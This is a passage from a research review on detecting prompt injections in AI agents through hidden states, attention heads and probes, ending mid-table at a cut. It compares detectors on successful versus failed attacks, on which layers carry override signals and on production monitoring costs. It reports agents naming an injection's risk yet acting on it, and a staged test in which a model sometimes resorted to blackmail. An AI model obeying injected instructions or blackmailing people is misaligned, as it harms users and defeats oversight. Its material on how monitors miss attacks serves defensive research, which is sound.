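where p is the share of exposed turns. With one exposed turn in six, this gives 0.42. For the best statement in Qwen3-8B, in which 15 to 18 percent of turns were exposed, the measured correlation was also 0.42. It therefore gives little reason to think that the probe reads this particular belief. In Kimi-K3, the correlation for the same statement was 0.57, somewhat more than its exposure rate of about 20 percent would explain.

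The other factor, γ, depends on how well a model answers the question and not on the probe, so some differences between the profiles may reflect the models' answers rather than the signals in their hidden states. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model. Its probe scored 0.979, the highest of all eight, but none of its beliefs about injections predicted exposure with an AUROC above 0.753. In the other seven models, the best belief reached 0.837 to 0.947. Qwen3.5-2B's hidden states thus contain a clear sign of exposure that its answers only partly reflect.

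Dong and colleagues also note that the three models whose top statement is about their own next response were the hardest to attack, and suggest that linking the signal to planning makes it more useful. Injections succeeded in 1.6 percent of exposed runs on average in these models and in 13.6 percent in the other five. But one of those five, Qwen3.5-2B, had a rate of only 3.0 percent, almost the same as Gemma's 2.8 percent. The top statement for Qwen3.5-2B was that untrusted content addresses the assistant directly, which has nothing to do with planning.

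## Do these signals mean that the injection has taken over?

Dong and colleagues' exposure probes detect that an agent has encountered an injection, whether or not it obeys. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey tested five detectors separately on successful and failed attacks to see which internal signals accompany obedience.

### Five detectors scored by outcome

Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each prompt contained a trusted task, such as summarising a document, and outside content with an injected instruction. Another language model judged every response twice, and a further judgment settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack succeeded only if the response visibly followed the injected instruction, so quoting it or warning about it didn't count. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

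The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating each of the two groups of attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts. None of the detectors was trained on the outcomes.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
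| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, the first three detectors did better on successful attacks and the last two did better on failed ones. A single score for all attacks would hide this difference. On Qwen, for example, Attention Tracker and PIShield have almost the same overall AUROC (0.794 and 0.793), but they catch different attacks.

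Both columns compare attacks with harmless prompts, so they don't directly measure how well a detector distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. The average scores give some indication. On Qwen, Attention Tracker averaged 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for failed ones, while PIShield averaged 0.594 for successful attacks and 0.856 for failed ones. Among attacks on Qwen, a high PIShield score therefore meant that the model had probably resisted.

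Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can more easily reject an injection it clearly recognises. But the wording of the attacks could also produce this pattern. One of their failed attacks openly demanded the hidden system prompt and unrestricted behaviour. In a successful one, an internal note in a support ticket asked for administrator details instead of a summary. Open demands are easier for a classifier to detect and for a model to refuse, even if the signal the classifier uses plays no part in the refusal.

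The choice of attacks may also account for some of these results. Gupta and Tembey took attacks that had failed, added text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, and included the versions that then succeeded in the test set. These make up 7 percent of the successful attacks on Qwen but 41 percent of those on Gemma, so a detector that only reacts to the added text would seem to track success on Gemma. This is unlikely to explain the result for Attention Tracker, whose advantage on successful attacks was about the same on both models (0.26 and 0.25). It could explain much of the result for the exposure probe, whose advantage was 0.06 on Qwen and 0.24 on Gemma.

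The comparison is also weak evidence about which method is best in its original form. The exposure probe was trained on multi-turn agent runs but scored single prompts here. The role probe measured how much the outside text resembled a system prompt, whereas Ye and colleagues had linked injection success to its resemblance to a user message. PIShield received the whole prompt instead of only the outside text. Both models are similar in size, and all prompts had the same format.

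### Attention that leaves the instruction

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, noticed that some attention heads look mostly at the trusted instruction in a harmless prompt but turn away from it when the data contains an injection. To measure this, they add up the attention that a head pays to the instruction from the last prompt token:

A = Σ (attention to token t), for all tokens t of the instruction

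They compute A for 30 harmless sentences and for the same sentences with a simple injection added. A head qualifies if

(μ_harmless − 4σ_harmless) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

where μ is the mean of A and σ its standard deviation. The condition selects heads whose attention differs consistently between the two cases, not just on average. In Llama-3-8B, about 0.3 percent of the heads qualify, or roughly 3 out of 1,024. The mean of A over the selected heads is the focus score, and a low score signals an attack. Selection matters a good deal, since on one dataset the AUROC was 0.986 with these few heads and 0.821 with all of them.

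In the five models that Hung and colleagues tested, most of the selected heads were in the first few layers or the middle ones. Gupta and Tembey found 19 such heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. In Qwen, they could search only every fourth layer, because the other layers don't use full attention.

This signal might track success because information from an injected instruction reaches the answer mainly through attention. Hung and colleagues had already found that types of attack with higher success rates drew more attention away from the trusted instruction. That result compares types of attack, so it doesn't show that the score predicts the outcome of an individual prompt. A model also has to attend to an injection to warn its user about it, so attention to the injected text doesn't necessarily mean that the model will obey it.

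The detector reduces all the selected heads to one number and applies a single threshold to it. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) applies the method in a more realistic agent setting and replaces the threshold with a trained classifier.

### Words that the model has not written

The Jacobian lens reads hidden states as words, so it can look for signs that the model has recognised the attack. To build it, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimated a matrix for each layer ℓ:

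Jₗ = E [∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

The derivative describes how a small change in the hidden state at position t changes the last layer's hidden state at the same or a later position t′. The average E runs over many positions and 1,000 prompts, which removes effects peculiar to one context. To read a hidden state, the lens applies this matrix and then the model's own output step:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

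When Claude read search results that contained a prompt injection, the lens showed "injection" and "fake", according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

One experiment suggests that the depth at which useful readings begin in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reflects a real change in the model, not only a weakness of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country name in the input with a mixture of two countries' vectors and measured the hidden state without the lens. In early layers, it changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38 percent of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other.

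Interventions show that these words can affect the answer. When researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has and swapped "spider" for "ant" in the hidden states, it answered 6 instead of 8. Another experiment suggests that recognising a situation can keep a model from misbehaving. In a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and the model never made a threat. When the researchers suppressed such words, it sometimes did. If recognising an injection similarly helps a model resist it, recognition should be strongest in failed attacks, as Gupta and Tembey found. But the blackmail experiment concerned a model's suspicion that it was being tested, and nobody has shown the same effect for injections.

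Gupta and Tembey built a detector that searches the lens readings for six words, including "injection", "fake" and "fraud", and for a longer list of related concepts. A classifier trained on clean and injected prompts combines the results. The readings come from up to four positions in the injected text, the start of the response and its first 20 tokens, so the detector partly reads what the model has already written. In one failed attack, Gemma's response described the outside content as a jailbreak attempt. The lens would register such words even if the model had not recognised the attack before answering, which may explain part of the gap between 0.788 on failed Gemma attacks and 0.519 on successful ones.

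### The same attention with different labels

A more direct way to compare presence and success is to keep the measurement fixed and change only what the probe has to predict. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, did this with six models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each attention head, they measured

ρ = S_instruction / (S_instruction + S_data + ε)

where S is the total attention from the last prompt token to each part of the prompt and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A value near 1 means that the head attends mostly to the trusted instruction, and a value near 0 means that it attends mostly to the data. One linear probe used these values to separate clean prompts from attacks. A second probe used the same values to separate successful attacks from failed ones, and its training data contained no clean prompts.

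The presence probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. When Qin and colleagues used its score to tell successful attacks from failed ones, the AUROC was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained on success. So attention before the answer contains a lot of information about whether an attack will succeed, but a probe trained on presence uses little of it.

The 0.953 may partly reflect the prompt template. Qin and colleagues used six templates, ranging from a bare task description to one that repeats the task after the data and includes a warning to ignore embedded instructions. When Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of a text, 265 of 500 attacks succeeded with the weakest template and none succeeded with the two strongest. With all six templates pooled, a predictor that uses only the template already scores 0.85.

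Results within a single template show that the probe does more than detect the presence of an injection. A presence detector would have blocked every attack, whether or not it succeeded. With the template that allowed 265 successes, the full system, which blocks a prompt only if both probes raise an alarm, blocked 93 percent of the successful attacks and 9 percent of the failed ones.

In some settings Attention Tracker tracks whether an injection succeeds, and in others only whether one is present. In the sentiment task with Qwen3-8B, it flagged every failed attack, but its AUROC on Gupta and Tembey's failed attacks was only 0.691 on their Qwen model. The kind of attack may explain the difference. Qin and colleagues put their attacks after the data and asked for an exact phrase, such as a film quote, which probably draws the model's attention even when the attack fails. Gupta and Tembey used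 more varied requests, many of them inside longer documents.

Predicting success may also be harder for agents than for such short tasks. Gupta and Tembey report that Dong and colleagues' probes on Qwen3-8B reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 when trained on exposure and 0.825 to 0.891 when trained on attack success. An agent can take several more turns before the attack succeeds or fails, and these agents chose their words partly at random, so the same hidden state could lead to different outcomes.

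### Naming the risk and acting anyway

A model that explicitly recognizes an injection may still fail to resist it. Dong and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's written reasoning in 634 turns that contained an injection and that their exposure probe had flagged. In 47.0 percent of these turns, the model named the risk in its reasoning but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it. In another 30.9 percent, it didn't discuss the risk. Dong and colleagues call this the knowledge–action gap. Undefended actions include more than successful attacks, so the 47.0 percent is not the share of turns in which the model obeyed the injection.

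Dong and colleagues also had a language model rewrite injections and kept versions that compromised the agent. Without retraining, the exposure probes detected these versions with an AUROC of 0.999 in Qwen3-8B and 0.992 in Gemma-4-31B. The signal for an injection's presence was therefore strong even when the attack succeeded, unlike PIShield's signal in the tests of Gupta and Tembey.

To close the gap, Dong and colleagues built a defence that inserts a short warning about injections at the start of the model's private reasoning whenever the exposure probe's score exceeds 0.5, and keeps doing so for the next three turns. They tested it in eight settings where attacks were especially effective, and compared it with a version that inserts the warning at every turn. The table gives the results, in percent, for four of the six models.

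| Model | Attack success: no defence | Always on | With probe | Harmless tasks completed: no defence | Always on | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 65.6 | 54.3 | 69.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 93.8 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

The warning stops most attacks, so these models can resist when their reasoning starts from the risk. Dong and colleagues take this as support for the gap, because the exposure signal becomes useful once the system connects it to the next action. But the always-on warning works about as well against attacks without using the signal, so the protection comes from the inserted text, and the probe mainly spares harmless tasks an unnecessary warning. The experiment doesn't show that the model itself starts to use the exposure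 signal.

### Different depths or different training?

If a model first registers an instruction and the instruction affects the answer only later, probes should be able to detect an injection's presence in earlier layers than its success. The results of Qin and colleagues' attention probes fit this order. When Mistral-Nemo summarised texts, the presence probe relied on 7 heads, mostly in early layers, and the success probe on 149 heads, mostly in middle and late layers. In the sentiment task with Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the most informative head was in layer 18 for presence and layer 29 for success.

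The training settings exaggerate this contrast. Qin and colleagues set the penalty for using many heads 60 times higher for the presence probe than for the success probe, which they could do because the presence probe still scored perfectly with only a few heads. The heads it dropped, including deeper ones, may carry the same information. The exposure probes of Dong and colleagues suggest this, because they still worked very well at layer 25 of the same model, Qwen3-8B, seven layers after the most informative head for presence.

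Gupta and Tembey's detectors also don't fit the expectation that deeper layers are generally better at revealing success. PIShield reads deeper layers than the exposure and role probes, but it does better on failed attacks. It reads layer 24 of 40 in Qwen and layer 20 of 30 in Gemma. The exposure probe, which does better on successful attacks, reads layers 18 and 10 respectively, and the role probe reads layers 20 and 16.

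A detector's training data seems to matter more than its depth. The increase from 0.707 to 0.953 came from changing the labels and training examples while keeping the attention values the same. Gupta and Tembey also attribute their results mainly to what each detector was trained to detect. But the label alone can't explain those results, because PIShield and the exposure probe favour opposite outcomes even though both were trained to detect an injection's presence and both read a hidden state at the end of the prompt. This difference may come from the kind of attack in their training data, since the exposure probe was trained on agent runs and PIShield on pairs of clean and injected prompts.

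A fair test of depth would train a presence probe and a success probe at every layer, using the same measurement and attacks with closely matched wording. Neither Gupta and Tembey nor Qin and colleagues did this. They also didn't change the heads' attention to see whether the outcome changed, so the shift in attention could be a by-product of what makes the model obey. The best causal evidence still comes from Yu, Xing and colleagues, whose editing experiment used a direction computed from hijacked and resisted runs. The edit lowered attack success on agent tasks, but most of the attacks that succeeded without it also succeeded with it.

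## Do overrides happen at the same depth across tasks, models and methods?

The evidence so far doesn't point to a shared depth. In Llama-3.1-8B alone, which has 32 layers, the layers that studies link to overrides range from 10 to 26. For injection detection, the best layers in 13 models range from 6 to 99 percent of the model's depth. Some of this variation comes from the models, but much of it comes from what researchers measured and how they picked a layer.

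### One model, layers 10 to 26

The table lists the findings for Llama-3.1-8B in order of depth. The first column gives the event each study measured: information becomes readable, the model makes a choice, or the answer appears as a word.

| Event | What the study located | Study | Layer of 32 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Point where probes for the winner of a system-user conflict stop improving | Zeng | 10–12 | 0.31–0.38 |
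| Choice | Steering towards the system prompt | Balp-Straffon and colleagues | 12 | 0.38 |
| Choice | Switch between memory and prompt | Minder and colleagues | 12–16 | 0.38–0.50 |
| Readable | Best layer for detecting an injection | Zou and colleagues | 14 | 0.44 |
| Readable | Best layer for the winner of a system-user conflict, difference of means | Balp-Straffon and colleagues | 14 | 0.44 |
| Readable | The same, logistic regression | Balp-Straffon and colleagues | 20 | 0.63 |
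| Written out | The prompt's answer becomes likely | Minder and colleagues | after 24 | above 0.75 |
| Readable | Best layer for the winner of a system-user conflict, mass-mean | Balp-Straffon and colleagues | 26 | 0.81 |

Some of these numbers don't conflict because they describe successive steps. The switch between memory and prompt comes first, and the word "London" follows about eight layers later. Successful steering at layer 12 doesn't establish that choices happen around this depth, because steering at other layers might work just as well. The steering direction matters too, since Zeng's vector at layer 12 changed answers regardless of role.

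The probe results for system-user conflicts are harder to reconcile, because all of them predict the winner from the last prompt token. They differ partly because Zeng reports an "elbow" and Balp-Straffon and colleagues report peaks. To find the elbow, Zeng smooths the accuracy curve, locates its peak and takes the earliest layer before it where the curve has flattened. The elbow therefore always comes before the peak, and on a long plateau the two can be many layers apart. The elbow also depends on which vector the probe reads, falling at layer 10 for the attention output, 11 for the residual stream and 12 for the feed-forward output.

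The measurements that peak at layers 14, 20 and 26 differ only in the type of probe used. Even the peak at layer 26 shows only where that type of probe works best, and the model may have resolved the conflict in a much earlier layer.

### Interventions disagree too

Interventions are better evidence of a choice than probes are, but they don't point to one depth either.

| What the intervention changed | Study | Model | Layer | Relative depth |
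|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or prompt | Minder and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12–16 of 32 | 0.38–0.50 |
| Repeated label or correct label | Liu | Pythia-1B | 7, 10 and 11 of 16 | 0.44–0.69 |
| Memory or prompt | Minder and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B | 27 of 42 | 0.64 |
| Which tool to call | Yu, Xing and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 18–22 of 28 | 0.64–0.79 |
| Which of two remembered facts to give | Pham and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 33 of 36 | 0.92 |
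| Colour in reality or in a painting | Steele and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 34 of 36 | 0.94 |

The model and the task both change from row to row, so the table can't separate their effects. The only task that appears twice is the choice between memory and prompt, and its depth differs between Llama and Gemma.

The methods are also biased towards different depths. The search by Minder and colleagues starts from the bottom of the stack, so when several ranges of layers would work, it returns one that ends early. Patching the last token one layer at a time is biased towards late layers.

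Minder and colleagues tried both approaches in Llama on the same kind of prompt. Their search replaced selected attention outputs, while an early experiment replaced the whole hidden state at the last token. Both methods placed the end of the choice at about layer 16, but they differed on when the remembered answer arrives. The search found that attention brings it in mainly at layers 13 to 18, whereas replacing the whole state suggested that it arrives mainly after layer 18 and is complete after layer 24.

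Minder and colleagues report that several sets of layers can achieve the same effect, so their result of "12 to 16" is best read as one sufficient set rather than a unique location. Patching only layers 15 and 16 did not bring back the remembered answer, which they take as a sign that layers after 16 also help to load it.

### One task, thirteen models

Depth can also be compared across models on one task, detecting whether an injection is present. The next table gives layers for two detectors that read the hidden state near the end of the prompt, with relative depth in brackets. The layers come from Zou and colleagues, who developed PIShield, from Dong and colleagues, who developed the exposure probe, and from *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, which fitted both detectors to two further models.

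| Model | Number of layers | Exposure probe | PIShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | – | 27 (0.75) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 34 (0.94) | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 7 (0.29) | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 2 (0.06) | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 18 (0.28) | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 18 (0.45) | 24 (0.60) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 | 10 (0.33) | 20 (0.67) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60 | 53 (0.88) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | – | 14 (0.44) |
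| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | – | 34 (0.43) |
| GLM-5.2 | 78 | 38 (0.49) | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 20 (0.83) | – |
| Kimi-K3 | 93 | 92 (0.99) | – |

The two Llama models best support a common relative depth, since their values are almost the same despite their very different sizes. But the relative depth of the exposure probe's best layer ranges from 0.06 to 0.94 within Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.88 within Gemma 4, so you can't predict the layer from a model's developer alone. Training may contribute to the differences, since the best layer also shifted between the base and assistant versions of two Qwen models.

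In Qwen and Gemma, the two models with both detectors, PIShield reads a deeper layer than the exposure probe, by 0.15 of the model's depth in Qwen and 0.33 in Gemma. Architecture can't explain this gap, because both detectors read the same model. The exposure probe was trained on agent runs and PIShield on pairs of prompts, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* chose each detector's layer using the same kind of data it was trained on. The depth therefore depends on which examples represent an injection, even when the label is nominally the same.

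Smaller differences in depth may mean nothing. Numbering layers from 0 instead of 1 shifts the relative depth by 0.04 in a 24-layer model. Researchers may also choose some layers by convention. The role probes in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* read layers at 0.50 and 0.53 of the depth, and Ye and colleagues had also reported their main results from the middle layers.

### When the best layer is arbitrary

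If many layers score almost equally well, it means little which one scores highest. Dong and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, with a standard learning rate and batch size, the AUROCs of the exposure probes at layers 12, 18 and 24 differed by only 0.006. Changing those two training settings moved the scores between 0.912 and 0.974, a range about ten times as large as the difference between these layers.

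A small validation set adds to the problem. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* selected PIShield's layer by accuracy on 170 pairs of prompts, so each prompt changes accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. When accuracy is nearly flat across layers, one or two prompts could decide which layer is selected. Ties went to the layer with the higher AUROC, then to the earlier layer.

The dataset used to select the layer can matter even more. Dong and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3-8B at four neighbouring tokens around the start of the assistant's turn. At three of these tokens, layer 4 scored best on the training data, but layers 24, 33 and 31 scored best on the strict test. An early layer can apparently carry enough detail to fit familiar attacks, while later layers generalise slightly better. The layers in the table come from the strict test, so a different test could give different layers.

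In Qwen3-8B, too, the layer of the best existing probe varied with the type of attack: it was layer 34 for the rewritten attacks that had compromised the agent and layer 15 for injections that told the model not to register them.

The best layer also depends on the token position, so a layer number is incomplete without the position. In the same model, the best layer on the strict test was between 24 and 34 at the start of the assistant's turn, 18 after the private reasoning and 9 after the tool call.

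### Do middle layers decide in every task?

Many of the results for Llama suggest that middle layers determine the answer and late layers output it. If ordinary tasks show the same pattern, it can't be used to identify an override.

Research supports the view that layers at different depths generally do different work. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Lad and colleagues divide the computation into four stages. The first, detokenization, combines pieces of words into meaningful units. Feature engineering then builds information about the context, and prediction ensembling turns this information into candidate next words. Finally, residual sharpening strengthens the final prediction and suppresses alternatives.

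Lad and colleagues also found that models are sensitive to skipping early or late layers but not middle ones. Middle layers could still be where the model decides, because if several of them contribute to a choice, the model can lose one and still make it.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses the tuned lens to track ordinary predictions through the layers of four open models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of these early predictions. A change of prediction between an early layer and the output is therefore normal, and isn't by itself evidence that the context has overridden a default reading.

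On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is A, B, C or D, and sentiment questions, where it is "positive" or "negative", the valid options usually became the top-ranked predictions within the first half of the model. The second half determined their order. In the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer.

To check this without the lens, Gupta and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from a sentiment prompt into a multiple-choice prompt. Pythia still answered with one of the four letters when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer after the transition between the two phases. Some shift is expected, because later layers can still read the multiple-choice question from the other tokens after an early patch. But the shift occurred close to the transition layer identified with the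 lens, which supports the division into two phases.

This order differs from what Minder and colleagues found. In multiple-choice questions, the candidate words appear first and the model selects between them later. In the memory conflict, Llama selects a source in layers 12 to 16, before "London" becomes likely. The difference may come partly from the instruments, since the tuned lens is trained to match the final output and Patchscopes isn't. Still, models don't seem to make the selection in middle layers and produce the answer in late layers on every task.

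Probes also work well in the middle of the network on tasks that don't involve overrides. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* cites work by Skean and colleagues in which intermediate hidden states often served other tasks better than final ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that probes for whether an answer is correct worked best at 56 to 70 percent of the depth in five models, including layer 21 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The search started at about 60 percent of the depth and could not have found a much earlier peak, so the agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it seems.

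Showing that a depth is specific to overrides requires comparing prompts that contain one with matched prompts that don't. Two experiments described earlier made this kind of comparison. Halawi and colleagues compared correct examples with false ones, and the predictions separated at 0.23 to 0.53 of the depth. Pham and colleagues compared models with and without contradictory memories, and these separated only in the final few layers. Both differences are specific to the conflict, but the first appears much earlier than the second.

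The stages also make it harder to compare token positions. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that later layers have minimal effect on predictions for future tokens. One reason is that once a layer has updated a token's hidden state, later tokens can read that update only in the remaining layers. So if an injected sentence influences the answer, other tokens probably have to read most of its contribution in the early or middle layers, even if the effect at the last token appears much later. In the circuit that Gao and Gao found for in-context examples, most of the heads that carry information to the last token likewise come after those that collect it at the label tokens.

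### Signatures spread over several layers

The sequence of predictions from the first layer to the last could distinguish an override even if no single layer does. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to obtain such sequences and reported detecting malicious inputs, including injected prompts, from them with high accuracy.

In later results, Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary trajectories also depend on the kind of task and the kind of word. In multiple-choice questions, the leading answer changes repeatedly in the second half of the model. Function words and punctuation tend to settle earlier than nouns and verbs. In a name such as "New York City", the first token takes more layers to settle than the next two. An unusual trajectory may therefore indicate a different task instead of an attack, so a trajectory detector needs normal examples of the same task for comparison.

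A more recent detector combines layers without translating them into words. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, compare an input's last-token hidden state at each layer with stored examples of harmless inputs and attacks. The score at layer ℓ is

pₗ = (attacks among the k nearest examples) / k

and the detector averages this score over a continuous range of layers R:

score = (1 / |R|) Σ pₗ, for all layers ℓ in R

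Here |R| is the number of layers in the range. Averaging avoids relying on one layer that may have come out best by chance, but it still requires choosing a range. Azov and colleagues tested seven candidate ranges, such as the first half or the last quarter of the layers, in three small models that process text and images.

The best layer ranges again had little in common. For text, the best range was the first half of the layers in Gemma-3-4B and Phi-3.5-vision and the second half in SmolVLM2. For images, it was the second half in Gemma, the second quarter in Phi and the last quarter in SmolVLM2. The text ranges are also weak evidence about injections, because the malicious texts in the validation set were all jailbreaks and only the image data contained injections.

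A shared range of layers worked well in some cases. Azov and colleagues chose settings for images on Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, including a range covering the last three quarters of the layers, and then applied them to Gemma-4-E2B, which they had not used to choose the settings. After they adjusted only the alarm threshold, the detector reached an F1 of 0.98 on images. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score, where 1 is best. The corresponding shared settings for text reached 0.79.

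In Phi-3.5, the shared settings with an adjusted threshold did slightly better on images than settings chosen for that model alone, with an F1 of 0.99 compared with 0.96. The settings that do best on validation data may therefore not do best on the test. The result doesn't show that the wider range is better, because other settings changed along with it. SmolVLM2 performed poorly with both shared and individual settings, so the approach doesn't work well on every model.

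An average across layers can also miss an entire kind of attack. With its own settings, the Gemma-3 detector missed 1 percent of the injections in one image dataset but all 140 in another, where the researchers had rendered written attacks as pictures. The Phi detector missed none in either dataset. When Azov and colleagues averaged Gemma's hidden states over all token positions instead of using the last one, the detector missed 24 percent of those 140 attacks.

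It is unclear whether combining layers improves detection. The closest single-layer method in the *SALLIE* experiments also transforms the hidden states differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. In Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues instead gave one probe the hidden states of three neighbouring layers. Its average AUROC was 0.956, slightly below the 0.964 for single layers. Neighbouring layers share much of their content through the residual stream, so including several gives a probe more numbers to fit but perhaps little new information.

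## Could a monitor reading these layers catch attacks in practice?

Companies already use probes to monitor their models, and in tests such probes catch most injections. A probe can flag suspicious tool outputs for a slower check instead of blocking them on its own, so its main drawback is false alarms. The usual tests don't reveal this drawback, because a probe can score well on them without detecting the injection itself.

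### A cheap filter and a slower check

An agent may read many emails, files and web pages, and a second language model needs about a second to check each one. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath describe the usual solution, in which a fast filter screens every tool output and sends only the suspicious ones to the slower model. A probe works well as the filter because the agent has already computed the hidden states the probe reads. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion.

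Anthropic uses a related arrangement in auto mode, which lets Claude act without asking for approval at every step. A prompt-injection probe scans tool outputs and adds a warning to the agent's context if one looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checks each action before it executes. The Decoder reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7 percent of the time without the probe and classifier, and never with them. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03 to 2.09 percent. Neither comparison measures the probe's effect separately.

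More detailed results are available for probes that look for harmful requests from users. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged only 0.05 percent for refusal. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier system, which ran one large classifier on everything. For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the final score combines both judgments:

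score = 0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (classifier score)

Combining the probe with the classifier works better than using the classifier alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe reads all layers at once, and versions that read fewer layers miss more jailbreaks. A monitor can therefore work even if no single layer is enough to detect every attack.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has used their findings to deploy such probes in Gemini. These read one layer from the middle of the model and consult a language model only in uncertain cases:

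- score ≤ τ₁: treat the request as harmless
- τ₁ < score < τ₂: ask the language model
- score ≥ τ₂: treat the request as harmful

A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

Both systems show that a probe can monitor a model without using too much compute. They provide less evidence about detecting injections, where the instruction may be as ordinary as sending an email and is wrong only because the user didn't request it.

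### How many alarms are real?

Most tool outputs are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If a is the share of outputs that contain an attack, c the share of attacks the probe catches and f the share of harmless outputs it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = a·c / (a·c + (1 − a)·f)

Suppose an agent reads a million tool outputs, 1 percent of them contain attacks, and the probe catches 95 percent of these.

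| False-alarm rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |

About half of the alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and about one in six at 5 percent. Checking all flagged outputs at one second each would take 5.4 hours at the lower rate and 16.4 hours at the higher one. That may be acceptable for a filter that only requests a second check, but a system that blocked every flagged output would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

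Attacks may also be rarer than 1 percent. Kale and Vishwanath use that same figure in their cost estimates but note that it exceeds estimates for web pages. At 0.1 percent, only about one in eleven alarms from a probe with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would be a real attack. AUROC doesn't reflect any of this because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

### Passing the test without detecting the injection

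Kale and Vishwanath examined what injection probes learn, using about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models. They first trained probes with Dong and colleagues' method, which takes harmless examples from the same attacked runs as the injection examples, but at moments when the agent has not just read an injection. The harmless and injection examples therefore also differ in how far along the conversation is and how much text the agent has just read.

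To test how well these differences predict injections, they fitted a classifier to seven numbers that require no access to the model. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the number of messages so far, and three are text lengths. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had seen in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. The position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. Adding the lengths helped because an injection usually makes a tool output longer.

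Dong and colleagues' strict test used new settings, but its harmless examples also came from attacked runs. A monitor could score well by using a shortcut that works equally well in the new settings, so the high scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

A better test changes only the text in question. Suppose an agent opens a bill that contains an injected payment request. Kale and Vishwanath built several other versions of the same moment:

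- The clean twin is the bill without the injection.
- The harmless look-alike keeps the injection's formatting but contains only a notice, for example that a meeting has moved.
- The harmless instruction is a sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The plain-text attack contains the attacker's request without its formatting.

A good probe flags only the plain-text attack among these four. The table shows the median percentage that the probes flagged across the six models, at the default threshold of 0.5. The "matched" columns show results for probes trained on improved data.

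| Version | Correct response | Standard, seen applications | Matched, seen applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | Ignore | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
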